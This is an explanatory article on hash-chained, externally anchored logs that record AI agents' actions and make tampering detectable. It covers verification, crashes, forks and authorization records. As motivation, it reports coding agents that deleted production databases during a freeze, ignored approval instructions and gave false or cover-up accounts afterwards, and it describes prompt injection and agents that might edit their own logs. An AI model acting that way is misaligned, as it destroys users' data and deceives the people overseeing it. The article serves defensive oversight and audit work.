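# Hash-chained logs of AI agent actions and their anchoring in external transparency logs

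## Why would an AI agent need a log that shows tampering?

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to its entries, but does not prevent them. Engineers have built such logs since the 1990s for digital timestamps, server records and website certificates. In 2026 several groups proposed tamper-evident log formats for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts on a computer as well as producing text. These formats appear in preprints and early drafts, and none is yet a standard.

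After an AI agent does harm, or after someone disputes what it did, the only detailed account is often a file on a machine that one of the interested parties controls. The company running the agent, an intruder, or the agent itself could have edited that file, which is why people want logs that show tampering.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when, by his account, it deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) put the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands, "panicked" at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback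 anyway and it worked, according to his post in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable, but much of the rest is disputed. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had published neither his exact prompts nor the entire sequence of events, questioned whether a quickly built test project deserved the word "production", and described a furious debate over who or what was at fault. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. At that point, the public had Lemkin's posts, his screenshots, and an explanation from the agent that had proved false on a point he could test. Replit hosts the agent, so it would presumably hold any fuller record, and it is a party to the dispute.

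A similar case followed nine months later, on 24 April 2026. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, says the coding agent Cursor deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Here too the agent "confessed", and Crane contacted lawyers. Such a confession is poor evidence either way, because the same model wrote it after the event and nothing ties it to the commands that actually ran.

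### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

Besides answering in text as a chatbot does, an AI agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Its model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as a command shell or an email client, and supply the arguments. The harness, the software that runs the model, reads each request and may check it against a rule or ask a person to approve it. The harness then carries out the call and puts the result into the model's next input. A long task can take thousands of these rounds.

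Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a prototype log in the preprint *Agent Flight Recorder*. They define an agent action as any discrete step in an agent's work: a tool call, a decision at an approval gate, a request to another agent, or an outside effect such as a file write. They argue that harm usually comes from a sequence of steps rather than a single one. For example, a routine command to clear a test database becomes a disaster if the agent picked up production credentials three steps earlier. Using the Replit case as their model, they want a record that lets an investigator establish which tool call ran, which safety rule evaluated it and whether a human approved it.

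The recorder is the component that writes such a record, and an entry is the record of one event. The payload is the full content of the event, such as a prompt or a tool result, which the recorder may store separately. Each agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent, keeps its own log. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and usually controls the machine that stores the log. Developers often put the recorder inside the harness because every tool call and result passes through there, but whoever controls the harness then also controls what reaches the recorder.

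Plenty of software already traces what agents do. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that these tools help a cooperative operator find faults, and are designed for settings where one party both produces and reads the log and can freely alter it. That is enough for debugging, but in a dispute the log is only as credible as the party that kept it.

### The cryptographic parts

Tamper-evident logs use standard tools, including hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a matching hash shows that the data is unchanged. A digital signature uses a secret key and a public key, and guarantees that someone who held the secret key signed exactly those bytes.

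In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so they have to recompute every later entry to hide the change. Doing so changes the hash of the latest entry, called the head. Anyone who holds a genuine head can therefore detect a change to any entry up to that point.

A Merkle tree does something similar for a batch of entries. The recorder hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the Merkle root. Someone who has the root can confirm that an entry belongs to the batch without seeing the other entries. This takes only a few other hashes, ten for a batch of 1,024. Finally, a timestamp is an outside party's confirmation that a hash existed at a given time. It guarantees that the data existed by then, but the data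 may be much older.

### Integrity, order, completeness and truth

People who praise a log as "verified" or "tamper-proof" often run together four properties that need different evidence.

| Property | Meaning | Question after a database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them | Is this the command as the recorder logged it that day? |
| Order | The entries stand in the sequence in which the recorder wrote them | Does the approval come before the deletion or after it? |
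| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | Did the agent run other commands that left no entry? |
| Truth | The entries describe what happened | Did a person approve, or did the software only log an approval? |

Hash chains concern the integrity and order of log entries. When an agent runs several tool calls at once, the chain shows only the order in which the recorder wrote them down. Bindschaedler and colleagues pass all entries through a single writer and tag the concurrent ones so that readers don't mistake the order of writing for cause and effect.

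The confusion does the most damage when the question is whether a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and both the signatures and the chain verify. But the firm's mail gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account in a period for which the log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, someone may have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have used the same account. Rechecking the log cannot show which of these happened.

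If two histories differ only in one unlogged email, the log is byte-for-byte identical in both, so no test that uses only the log can tell them apart. Adding signatures or outside commitments over the same entries doesn't help. Zhao uses this to prove that, in a model where the audited party may omit actions, records from that party alone cannot establish that nothing is missing. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, relies on the same result. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their design.

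A hash chain doesn't show whether entries are true, since it preserves a false entry just as well as an accurate one. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected because the harness's log was already false or incomplete before anyone hashed it. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction between the integrity of records and their truth. ISA 315, their standard on identifying risks of misstatement, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event).

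*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a log format for AI systems on modest or disconnected hardware. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires after six months at most; this version, 00, is dated 3 September 2026. The draft separates internal consistency, completeness against an external anchor, and existence at a point in time. It uses "completeness" in a narrow sense. Comparing the log with a value stored elsewhere can show whether recorded entries have since gone missing, but not whether the software recorded every action. The draft also expressly makes no claim that the software recorded actions truthfully.

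### Intruder, agent and operator

How useful a log is also depends on who might want to falsify it. The usual suspect is an outside intruder. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and can then edit, delete, or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different people. Entries from before the break-in can still be checked if a copy of them, or a commitment to them, had already left the machine. Later entries can't be trusted, because the attacker controls the recorder.

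The agent itself is a newer threat to the log. It can often run shell commands and write files, sometimes on the machine that holds its log, and it can damage that log by accident as easily as on purpose. Lemkin complained, in posts that The Register quoted, that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Whether or not "covering up" is the right description of a language model's behaviour, an account of the agent's conduct should not depend on what the agent writes. An outsider can also steer an agent without breaking into anything, by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection.

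The operator is the hardest of the three to guard against. It controls the machine, the recorder and usually the signing keys, and it may have a motive to alter the log once the harm carries legal liability. It can replace the whole chain with another in which every hash and signature is correct. If one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes damage, neither company has reason to accept the other's log, however carefully it was chained. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which makes sense because it makes little difference to people outside the firm which of them left an entry out.

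Some deployments don't need to guard against their own operator. For internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. An outside party becomes worth involving when whoever reads the log may end up in a dispute with whoever keeps it.

### From timestamps to Certificate Transparency

Hash-chained records were designed from the start to address distrust of the record-keeper. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta asked how people could rely on a timestamping service that might backdate documents. They proposed linking each timestamp to the previous one by a hash, so that the service could not insert a backdated timestamp without breaking the links after it. Tree-shaped variants appeared within a year or so, and the company Surety opened the first commercial service in January 1995. Such services publish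 their latest link somewhere prominent and hard to alter, such as a printed newspaper.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, introduced hash chains to the logs of computers that an attacker might capture. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt its boundary between protected entries from before a compromise and untrustworthy ones from after it. However, verifying one entry among millions is slow with a long chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, addressed this with tree structures whose proofs grow only with the logarithm of the log's length.

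Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, applied the approach to the public internet. Browsers use certificates to recognise genuine websites, but a certificate authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency lists certificates in public append-only logs, which site owners can search for certificates they never requested. Amazon's CloudTrail adopted part of the idea for commercial cloud logging by issuing chained digests of its log files. But a customer who checks those digests still has to trust Amazon, so the digests are no help in a dispute with Amazon.

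Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their cryptography as standard. The change they see is that software agents now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that once came only from human operators and cloud services.

### A local chain with outside anchors

Most of the agent proposals combine the older ideas in two layers. In the first, the recorder appends an entry for each event to a hash chain on its own machine, which requires no network connection and very little computation. The operator could rebuild that chain, so in the second layer the recorder periodically sends an anchor, which is either the chain's head or the Merkle root of a batch of entries, to a party outside the operator's control. The anchor may be kept by a timestamping authority, a public blockchain (the choice of Bindschaedler and colleagues), or a transparency service, which registers signed statements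 in an append-only log and returns a receipt. An auditor who later receives the entries recomputes the hash and compares it with the anchor, which won't match if the chain has been rebuilt.

An anchor sent to an outside party can be as small as 32 bytes and reveals none of the log's content. Sending every entry instead would be simpler in principle, but payloads may contain customer data or trade secrets, and an agent that makes thousands of calls would have to wait on a network or work without one.

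Anchoring in batches leaves a compromise window, the time since the last anchor, during which new entries can be rewritten without detection. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the window lasts 100 seconds with 100 entries to a batch and one event per second. For a robot that works beyond any network, or a site whose rules forbid outside contact, it may last as long as the deployment. Sparysh and Verteletskyi wrote their format for such places. They require a checker to report the externally witnessed range of a log separately from the unwitnessed remainder, and a log with no outside witness must be marked as such.

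## How does an agent instance build and check its chain offline?

A recorder needs only a signing key, a hash function and a file on the agent's machine to keep a hash chain. The basic algorithm takes a few lines of code. Most of the work goes into handling byte formats, parallel tool calls and crashes, because each can break a chain that nobody has tampered with.

### From event to entry

The recorder starts with entry 0, which records the agent instance's identifier, public key and software version. Every later hash depends on this entry, so nobody can present the chain as another instance's without recomputing every hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft now at version 01, recommends adding a hash of the agent's configuration, a list of its enabled tools, and a note on whether the agent or a separate component writes the log.

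Entry 0 has no predecessor, so a format needs a placeholder for the previous hash. Sharif uses an explicit null. Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), an open format published by the company VERIDIC, uses 32 zero bytes. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". The choice doesn't affect security, but a verifier written for one placeholder will reject a chain that starts with another.

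For each event, the recorder then does the following:

1. Take the next sequence number and the hash of the latest entry.
2. Combine them with the description of the event, and write the result in canonical form.
3. Hash those bytes.
4. Sign the hash with the instance's secret key.
5. Append the entry, its hash and its signature to the log file.
6. Flush the file to disk, and only then accept the next event.

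With H for the hash function, the rule for the hash of entry i is:

h(i) = H(canonical form of entry i, which includes h(i−1))

The flush in step 6 matters because operating systems hold recent writes in memory, where a power cut would erase them. For consequential actions, the recorder should also flush the entry before the harness carries out the call. Otherwise a crash can leave a payment missing from the log. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work.

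The formats differ over where the signature goes. Emirdag signs the hash and keeps the signature outside the chain, as in the steps above, so the verifier must check that every entry has one. Sharif adds the signature to the entry and has the next entry's link cover it too, so removing a signature breaks the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, offers the option of a keyed hash, which takes less computation than a signature. A keyed hash exposes changes by someone who can write to the log but lacks the key, although only holders of the secret key can check it.

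### The invoice agent

Suppose a firm's agent pays a supplier's invoice for 4,900 euros. Its recorder writes eight entries, and h0 to h7 stand for their hashes.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash in the entry | Hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start: identifier, public key, software version | 32 zero bytes | h0 |
| 1 | Read invoice | h0 | h1 |
| 2 | Obtain payment grant | h1 | h2 |
| 3 | Policy decision | h2 | h3 |
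| 4 | Payment call for 4,900 euros | h3 | h4 |
| 5 | Bank response | h4 | h5 |
| 6 | Confirmation email | h5 | h6 |
| 7 | Close | h6 | h7 |

If a disk fault or a careless script changes 4,900 to 490 in entry 4, the entry's hash no longer matches the h4 stored in entry 5. To hide the change, someone would have to rebuild entries 4 to 7 and sign them again, which requires the signing key.

### Why the exact bytes matter

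A hash function works on bytes, and the same data can take many byte forms. Two programs might write the core of entry 4 in JSON, the text format that most of these logs use, like this:

```
{"amount":4900,"currency":"EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4900}
```

Both lines are 32 bytes long and hold the same data, because the order of fields in a JSON object carries no meaning. But their bytes differ, so SHA-256 gives unrelated hashes. If the recorder hashed the first line and a database later returned the second, the verifier would report a changed entry although the payment data was intact. An extra space, or 4900.0 in place of 4900, would also change the hash.

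*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines a single way to write each piece of JSON data. It is RFC 8785, an informational document and not an internet standard. JCS removes the spaces between elements, sorts field names at every level, and prescribes one form for each number and string. It converts every variant above to the first line.

JCS treats every number as a double-precision floating-point number, which represents whole numbers reliably only up to about 9,007 trillion. Written as JSON numbers, the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992. Entries that name different accounts could then have the same hash, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as strings. JCS also leaves Unicode text unchanged, so an accented letter stored as one character hashes differently from the same letter stored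 as a plain letter plus an accent, even though they look identical.

The main alternative is the deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format specified in the RFC Editor's *RFC 8949 CBOR* (2020). The deterministic rules require the shortest encoding of each number, an explicit length for every list and map, and keys sorted by their encoded bytes. CBOR encodes integers and floating-point numbers differently, so a log format that uses it has to fix the type of each field as well as its name. For example, the integer 4900 becomes the bytes 19 13 24, while the floating-point number 4900.0 becomes f9 6c c9.

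The CBOR rules are easy to get wrong. RFC 8949 defines two possible key orders, bytewise and shortest-first. The code documentation in Docs.rs' *cbor2 1.0.3* uses the keys 100 and −1 to show how they differ, but swaps the two results. The key 100 encodes as 18 64 and −1 as 20, so bytewise order puts 100 first. A format that uses only text keys avoids this problem. In October 2025, an IETF draft was still adding definitions and examples to the CBOR rules, without technical changes.

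Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR for their prototype because JSON doesn't fix number formats, key order or Unicode variants. JCS does fix number formats and key order, so their objection is weaker against it than against ordinary JSON. Like JCS, CBOR doesn't merge Unicode variants, because it compares text byte by byte. CBOR is more compact and stores 64-bit integers exactly, but people can read a JSON log without special tools. Either format works if the recorder and verifier follow the same rules, and storing the payment as 490,000 cents avoids fractions in both.

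*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), an Internet-Draft of August 2026, specifies a different way to link entries. The recorder hashes the previous line of the file exactly as it stands, including any fields the verifier doesn't recognise, so checking a link requires no canonical form. However, reformatting the file breaks the chain, even if the data doesn't change. The signatures still need a canonical form because they cover only a fixed set of fields.

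Whatever the byte format, the hash has to cover the fields that matter. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in September 2026, hashes seven fields joined by colons: row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, timestamp and previous hash. It doesn't hash the tool call's inputs or outputs, so someone could replace the payee in the inputs of entry 4 and the chain would still verify, although Stone claims that the chain reveals a change to any field. Joining the fields with colons is also a weakness, because two different rows can produce the same string if a field contains a colon. Emirdag avoids this by writing the length of the agent's identifier before the identifier itself.

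### The verifier

A verifier needs the log and a public key that it trusts. If it also has a head and an entry count kept somewhere else, it can check where the log ends. Combining the checks in these proposals gives roughly this procedure:

```
previous = 32 zero bytes
for i = 0, 1, 2, ... to the end of the log:
    if entry i does not parse or lacks a field:    report MALFORMED at i
    if its sequence number is not i:               report WRONG NUMBER at i
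    if its previous hash differs from previous:    report BROKEN LINK at i
    h = H(canonical form of entry i)
    if h differs from the stored hash of entry i:  report CHANGED ENTRY at i
    if the signature on h fails:                   report BAD SIGNATURE at i
    previous = h
if a head or count kept elsewhere differs:         report WRONG END
```

If someone changes only the amount in entry 4, the verifier reports a changed entry and a bad signature at entry 4, and a broken link at entry 5. Storing each entry's own hash makes the fault easier to locate. Sharif's format stores only the previous hash, so a change in entry 4 appears as a break at entry 5.

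Most errors also have innocent causes:

| Report | Example in the invoice log | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Only half of entry 5 is in the file | Power cut during the write |
| Wrong number | Entry 7 follows entry 5 | Loss of part of the file |
| Broken link | Two entries both contain h0 | Two writers at the same moment |
| Changed entry | Entry 4 no longer hashes to h4 | Disk fault, or software that rewrote the JSON |
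| Bad signature | Entry 6 fails under the trusted key | A key change unknown to the verifier |
| Wrong end | The log ends at h5, but the head kept elsewhere is h7 | The auditor received an older copy |

Existing verifiers report less. The one in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* returns the number of events checked and the position of the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, distinguishes sequence gaps, wrong predecessors and wrong row hashes. Sharif's draft requires verifiers to flag any mismatch as tampering, but it also lists crashes and storage faults among the causes of a broken chain. A report that gives the position and type of the error without assuming a cause is more useful to an investigator.

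Sahu forbids verifiers to skip a line they can't read, because someone may have inserted an unreadable or unsigned line. Verifiers should be equally strict about duplicate field names. RFC 8949 notes that some general-purpose CBOR readers keep only one of the duplicates, so two auditors could read different values from the same entry even though its hash is valid. JCS doesn't allow duplicates.

Checking the links alone misses some faults. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the plain hash chain revealed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. Signing every entry exposes an edit to the final entry by someone without the key, but not its deletion. If entries 6 and 7 are deleted from the end of a log, entries 0 to 5 still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall*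 notes of chains in general. Its verifier can therefore also check the log against a head and an entry count stored elsewhere. A missing close entry may indicate truncation, but a crash also leaves the log without one.

The trusted key must also come from outside the log. Entry 0 contains a public key, but anyone can generate a new key and build a consistent chain around it. Sahu therefore requires comparing the key in the log with one obtained independently. Stone packs the log, public key and a Python verification script into one archive, which is convenient offline, but whoever prepares the archive could replace the script with one that always reports success. Even the genuine script may skip the signature check and still exit with a success code if the computer lacks a suitable library. An auditor should run a separate copy of the verifier.

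For a long-running agent, Sharif allows an auditor who has already verified the whole chain to check only the latest records. The auditor would keep the last verified head and resume from there instead of starting again at entry 0.

### Parallel tool calls

If the invoice agent reads the invoice and requests the payment grant at the same moment, both events reach the recorder while h0 is the latest hash. If two threads each build an entry, both entries have the number 1 and contain h0, and the verifier rejects one even though both are accurate.

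The usual remedy is to allow only one writer. *enclawed* (2026), a hardening framework for single-user AI assistants, puts every write in a queue so that two callers, such as the ordinary logger and a network guard reporting a blocked connection, can't use the same last hash. Emirdag accepts either a queue or a lock for each agent. Emirdag also lets an outside custodian assign the numbers, but the recorder then has to wait for a reply before writing each entry, which rules out offline work.

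When calls run in parallel, events may reach the queue out of order. Sharif requires each timestamp to be no earlier than the one before it, and also wants it to show when the event happened rather than when the recorder hashed it. An honest log can't always satisfy both rules when events arrive out of order. Emirdag's format stores the time of the action and the time of capture separately, and orders entries by sequence number alone.

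### Crashes and restarts

If the power fails while the recorder is writing entry 5, the file may end with half a line. On restart, the recorder should check the chain up to the last complete entry and continue from there. Sharif requires it to insert an error entry that documents the gap, and to preserve the broken chain and any recovered data. The recorder can do this by moving the fragment to a separate file and putting its hash in the error entry. If the fragment stays in the log, the verifier can never report overall success for that file under Sahu's rules.

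Repairing the log file doesn't show whether the bank made the payment. After this crash, the log contains the payment call in entry 4 but no bank response. The bank may have paid before the power failed, or it may never have received the request. Before the agent retries, it or a person has to ask the bank and should log the answer. Writing an entry before the call at least ensures the log shows that a payment may have been made.

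Sharif also covers agents that stop without writing a close entry. Monitoring software should detect these "orphaned" sessions and add an artificial close entry with the outcome "failure". The monitor would then be a second writer on the chain, so it should send the entry through the recorder.

After a restart, an agent can either start a new chain or continue the old one. In Sharif's format, each session starts a new chain with no previous hash, even when the agent keeps its identifier. Nothing connects one session to the next, so losing a whole session leaves no broken link. Emirdag uses one continuing chain for each agent. The invoice agent could do the same by recording its restart as entry 8, which would contain h7. If separate chains are more convenient, entry 0 of the new chain can include h7 as the head of the previous chain.

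A change of key or software needs its own entry, because entry 0 describes only the original state. For key changes, Emirdag provides a key-rotation record. The verifier checks entries before this record with the old key and entries after it with the new key, so the operator has to keep the old public key available.

### Restored snapshots

Operators often restore machines from saved copies, which can fork a chain without any intent to deceive. Suppose the operator saves the invoice agent's machine after entry 3. The agent continues to entry 7, then the disk fails. The restored machine's log ends at h3, so the recorder writes a new entry 4 that contains h3, just as the original entry 4 did.

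There are now two chains, which share entries 0 to 3 and differ after that. Each has correct links, numbers and signatures. When Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately created forks, checks on a single log detected none of them. The researchers could identify a forked chain only by comparing it with anchors of the original. A restored snapshot leaves the same pattern in the log as a deliberate fork, so cryptographic checks alone can't show whether a fork was accidental or fraudulent. The agent may also pay the invoice again, because the restored log shows no payment.

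If a restoration returns all of the recorder's state to an earlier point, the recorder can't detect it. It needs data that the snapshot doesn't cover, such as the latest head and entry count on a separate disk, which it can compare with its log when it starts. If the log is behind, the safest course is to start a new chain with a new identifier and key, and to name h3 in its first entry as the point where it branches off. The operator should keep the abandoned branch, since it may contain the only record of a real payment. The same procedure applies when someone copies a snapshot to run two agents at once.

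If an outside custodian receives every entry, as in Emirdag's design, it detects the fork at the next contact. It rejects any entry whose previous hash doesn't match the hash of the last entry it admitted. An agent that stays offline may continue on the wrong branch for weeks.

### Sub-agents and log rotation

An agent may split a task among sub-agents that run in parallel. Sharif forbids branches within a session, so each parallel path gets its own session, which is identified in the delegation entry in the parent's log. Emirdag also keeps a separate chain for each agent, with no fixed order between chains. Separate chains avoid a queue that all the sub-agents would have to share, but an investigator must then work out the order of entries across several logs.

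Hashes can link the logs at the points where agents exchange work. If the invoice agent delegated reading the invoice to a sub-agent, it could record the delegation as an entry, and the sub-agent could put that entry's hash in its own entry 0. The sub-agent's log must then have started after the delegation. When the result comes back, the invoice agent records the sub-agent's head, which shows that the sub-agent's entries up to that head came earlier. Between these two links, the hashes don't establish the order of events across the logs. Sharif suggests aligning them by the timestamps of delegation records, but that depends on both agents' clocks. Sahu insists that an auditor who later combines the logs into one timeline leave the original lines unchanged.

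Large logs also need rotation, which means regularly closing one file and opening another. The simplest method is to continue the numbering and put the last hash of the old file in the first entry of the new one, so that a verifier can treat the files as one chain. Stone instead stores the hash of the previous compressed archive alongside the new one. This also works, but the operator has to keep the archive itself unchanged, since compressing the same log again can produce different bytes. Exports to other formats can't replace the original files. Sharif warns that spreadsheet exports lose optional fields, which an auditor needs to recompute the hashes.

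### Working without a network, and without trusted time

The agent's machine can generate the key and canonicalize, hash, sign, write and flush each entry offline. A verifier can also check the links and signatures offline once it has the log and the trusted public key. It must get the key through a separate channel, but can do so in advance, for example when an engineer installs the agent. It can also get any head and entry count kept elsewhere before the check, since someone could carry them from the agent's machine on paper or a memory stick.

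Trusted time needs an outside party. A timestamp in an offline log comes from the machine's own clock, which may be wrong and which the operator can set. Checking that timestamps never go backwards catches some errors, but it doesn't catch a clock that is two days slow or a log written in one minute with invented times spread over a day. A log can also fail this check without tampering if the agent reconnects and corrects a fast clock, because the next timestamp may be earlier than the last. The recorder should therefore log the correction as an event.

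Emirdag includes the timestamp in each chain hash and argues that a receipt therefore proves "who, when, and what". The hash protects the recorded time against later changes by anyone without the key, but it can't show that the time was right, because the agent's own platform supplies the timestamp.

Sharif suggests narrowing the range by comparing the log with timestamps in the replies of external tools. If the bank's response in entry 5 carries the bank's own time and signature, the agent can't have written entries 5 to 7 before that time, assuming the bank's clock is right. The operator could still have written them a month later, and only an outside timestamp on h7 would set a latest possible time.

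## What should an entry say about identity, authorization, inputs and outputs?

A chain can pass every check and still be useless in a dispute if its entries contain little more than "payment sent". If the supplier in the invoice example complains that the 4,900 euros never arrived, an investigator would want to know which software sent the payment and for whom, who allowed it, what the agent read beforehand, and what the bank did with the request. The drafts for agent logs cover these points unevenly. Most of what a recorder writes about them is only the operator's account until someone checks it against another party's record.

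### Identity

A name like "the invoice agent" can mean a product, one company's configuration of it, or a single running copy. An entry should therefore identify the agent instance, the model and its version, the harness build, the operator, and the person the agent acts for. Details that stay the same can go in entry 0.

The drafts define "the agent" differently. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the Evidence Envelope format to SCITT, the IETF's architecture for transparency services. The format's agent identifier stays the same across restarts and model updates, while a separate, optional identifier distinguishes running copies. If an operator runs two copies and leaves the optional field empty, the log doesn't show which copy paid an invoice. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) puts the agent's identity and version in one field and the accountable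 organisation in another.

Operators should never give an old identifier to a new agent, because old entries would then seem to describe the new agent's conduct. For platforms that run many agents for each customer, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) specifies identifiers that the platform can't reassign.

Emirdag's version field combines the names and versions of the model and the agent framework, but someone can modify the harness without changing its version number. A hash of the harness build would reveal the modification. Zhao would also log the versions of the tool definitions and of controls such as the approval gate, because without them nobody can check a claim that the deployed agent is the documented one. Mih recommends adding a special entry whenever the model or a policy changes, and calls the period between two such changes an "epoch". These epochs are unrelated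 to the batches used for anchoring.

All these fields depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Sahu calls the agent and user names in an entry "attribution, not authentication" unless an external identity system backs them. Sharif requires a field that rates the strength of that backing on a five-level scale. At L0 the agent has no cryptographic identity, at L2 an outside authority has vouched for it, and at L4 both sides of an exchange verify each other and check for revoked credentials. But the recorder also writes the level, so an auditor still has to see the credentials.

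### Checking authorization with the issuer

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling agents with OAuth 2.0, the framework that already lets apps use someone's account without their password. An authorization server issues a grant, and the agent receives an access token to present to a service such as a bank. The token can identify the agent, the user, the service and the permitted scope.

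An entry for an action authorized by a token should contain the token's issuer, its identifier or hash, its scope, and its expiry, along with the version of the operator's policy and the decision reached under it. The log should not contain the token itself, because anyone who read the log could try to use it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging identifiers or hashes instead. They also forbid giving the model access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make it disclose them.

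Several formats leave out what an auditor would need to look up the grant. Emirdag's authorization field includes the token type, scopes, intended service and expiry, but not the issuer or the token's identifier. An operator could add a grant number under external references, but the format doesn't require one. Sharif's entry for a tool call has an optional field for the authorization mechanism, but values such as "bearer_token" give only the kind of credential, not the particular grant.

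Zhao uses a constructed case to show why the lookup matters. A firm's document agent emails files to outsiders. Before each such email, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant for the recipient and the attachment's hash. In the agent's log, the entry for email tx-19 contains grant number g-5531. The authorization server's log shows that a user approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash. The mail gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash from the attachment. Three separately written records agree, so Zhao concludes that the email met the policy. The agent's entry alone could not support that conclusion, because a recorder can write down the number of a grant that has expired, is for another recipient or never existed.

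The lookup depends on the type of token. If the token is signed, an auditor can check the signature offline with the issuer's public key, but the signature doesn't show whether the issuer had revoked the token before the agent used it. Other tokens are random-looking strings, and a service has to ask the authorization server what they permit. The server reports only whether the token is active now, so to check a past action, such as a payment made last spring, the auditor needs the server's log of grants. The verdict on Zhao's email tx-31 is "undecidable" because the agent's entry contains no grant and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour.

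Even a genuine, unexpired token may not cover the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a valid token from sufficient delegated authority for a specific request. If the invoice agent held a general payment token and followed instructions in a fraudulent invoice to pay a stranger, the bank would accept the token, although no one had delegated that payment. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them.

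### Approvals and the arguments they cover

A person who clicks "approve" on a payment approves a payee, an account and an amount. If the entry contains only "approved by finance", readers can't rule out that the harness used the approval for another payment, or that the model changed the account number after the click. The recorder should log the arguments the person approved, or their hash, and the harness should compare them with the request before sending it. One approval can cover a batch if it lists every item. Zhao's policy allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

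It also matters where the approval took place. In Zhao's case, email tx-23 went to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat interface. The agent's entry contains the confirmation but no grant, and the authorization server's log has no grant covering the email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that its agent followed the policy in March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account.

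Kasselman and colleagues likewise say that confirmations an agent framework collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and that the agent must bind them to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The IETF working group on workload identity has since adopted their draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS), according to the original draft's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026. The sentence on confirmations comes from the last version before adoption, dated July 2026, and Zhao quotes it unchanged from version 00 of the working group's draft.

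The authorization server could turn a click into a grant by sending a notification to the user's phone and issuing the grant once the user accepts. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when a task needs confirmation halfway through. It doesn't work at all for an agent without a network connection. That agent has to obtain its grants before it disconnects, so someone has to predict which payees and amounts it will need.

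The content that AIMS requires in an audit log is thinner than its position on approvals would suggest. The July version lists seven minimum items:

- the authenticated agent identifier
- the user or system that delegated the task, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- the risk assessment that influenced the decision
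- any later revocation or remedy, and its cause

The list doesn't cover the action's arguments, and Zhao reports the same omission in version 00 of AIMS. An entry such as "send payment: allowed" would meet the minimum for that item without a payee or amount. An investigator could use the linking identifier to find the arguments in the bank's records, but those records show what the agent sent, not what a person approved. Since the list is only a minimum, operators can add the arguments, and they should do so for payments and messages.

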